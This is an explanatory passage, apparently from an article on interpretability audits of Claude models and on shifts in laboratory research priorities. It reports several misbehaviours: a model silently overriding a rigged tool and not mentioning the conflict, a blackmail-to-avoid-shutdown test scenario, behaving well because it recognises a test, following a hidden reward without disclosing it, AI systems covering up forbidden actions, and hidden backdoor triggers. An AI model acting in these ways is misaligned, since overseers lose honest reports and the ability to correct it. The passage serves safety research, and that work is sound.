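Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model later used and hardly mentioned others.

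The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they then found such examples. This is the strongest of the audit findings because the autoencoder led to a specific claim that anyone with the training data could check. Retraining without the faulty examples would test whether they caused the behaviour.

In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph was consistent with this, as features for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

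The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports the arithmetic part of the account but provides little evidence about whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

### Editing a description to test it

A researcher can also test a description by changing it. The reconstructor turns the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and the difference between them, $\Delta$, gives a direction to add to the model's own activation $h$:

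$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. When Opus 4.6 was about to write a line rhyming with "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse and applied the change at that one token. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

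Replacing the activation outright with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same method worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so a failed edit may mean the researcher chose the wrong layer.

The "mouse" edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. Since the edit did not name odd or even numbers as the answer, it probably changed how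 the model represented the reward. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's choice, and the effect did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Measuring a suspicion that nobody can check

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

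To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader read each token's description. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one description referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
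| Coding test with a chance to do damage | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Internal Claude Code use | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

In the damage test, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. Ten of the 16 evaluations in the study had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

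A transcript counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions an evaluation, so small errors can greatly change the rate. If 0.5% of descriptions mentioned an evaluation by mistake, about 22% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate on real conversations suggests that mistakes are much rarer than that on ordinary text. They could be more common on benchmark questions, where the verbaliser might detect the format even if the model under study had not.

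The model's beliefs can't be observed directly, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have. They compared tests with real use, rewrote eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" in the model's activations. The measure rose and fell as expected, although several of the differences from the rewriting were within the noise. The steering result is not fully independent evidence, because the autoencoder reads activations that contain the added direction, and its output may simply reflect that. On three evaluations, however, subtracting the direction also reduced how often the model said that it was being tested.

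On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model voiced suspicion, mainly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Even tokens right beside the voiced suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare conditions. A score of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

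When the right answer isn't known, auditors can confirm some of their findings but can't tell how much they missed. In the game with the planted motive, the equipped agents failed at least 85% of the time. That rate may not apply to other models or to human investigators, but it is a good reason not to treat an audit that finds nothing as proof that a model has no hidden aims.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

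Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that progress towards that goal had disappointed them, in their own work and elsewhere. They name obstacles including features that share directions, self-repair after ablation, and persistent errors in learned dictionaries. The computation is also much longer when agents use tools over many turns.

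Nanda and colleagues take their main example of the alternative from Anthropic. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an existing set of safety tests, its rate of bad behaviour dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that, in this type of work, it is difficult to show that the model changed because it no longer recognised a test rather than because of the intervention's side effects.

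The team now judges research by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a larger goal. Extracting a planted motive is one example. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and felt that it learned much more once it tried them on tasks. Probes built on sparse features mostly failed to generalise better than ordinary probes, but the features were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

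A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change by Anthropic's team. The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, and now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, which has increased demand for investigations into the causes of particular incidents. The team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise.

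These changes raise the standard of usefulness for studies of a single head or neuron. As a proxy task, a careful account of head 10.7 would have little value unless it helped someone predict or fix a behaviour that matters. But investigating one incident is also a narrow query, about a few tokens in one transcript, and may need this kind of close work after a quicker tool has found where to look. The analysis of 491 and 492 followed this order, using readable descriptions and then an attribution graph.

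### The case for continuing

Critics of the change doubt that researchers can tell in advance which knowledge will be useful. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that planning for useful results within ten years discourages this kind of discovery. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements, so researchers who think such improvements can reduce the risk should generally prefer them.

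*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that if a project has to beat simple methods on a task, the work that survives will be whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone understood the model better. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for and doesn't show which part of the activation led to a description.

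The autoencoder did lead researchers to the faulty training data, although the objection describes the method's weaknesses fairly. The objection is stronger for problems that today's tasks don't include. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception.

A model may also hold information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe it, even though methods that examine the mechanism could detect it. An auditor who relied on readable descriptions would then miss the trigger, while a study of individual components might find it. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the ambitious programme will succeed with more time, and call it "one bet among several". But they would judge it by its results on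 tasks, a standard its defenders dispute.
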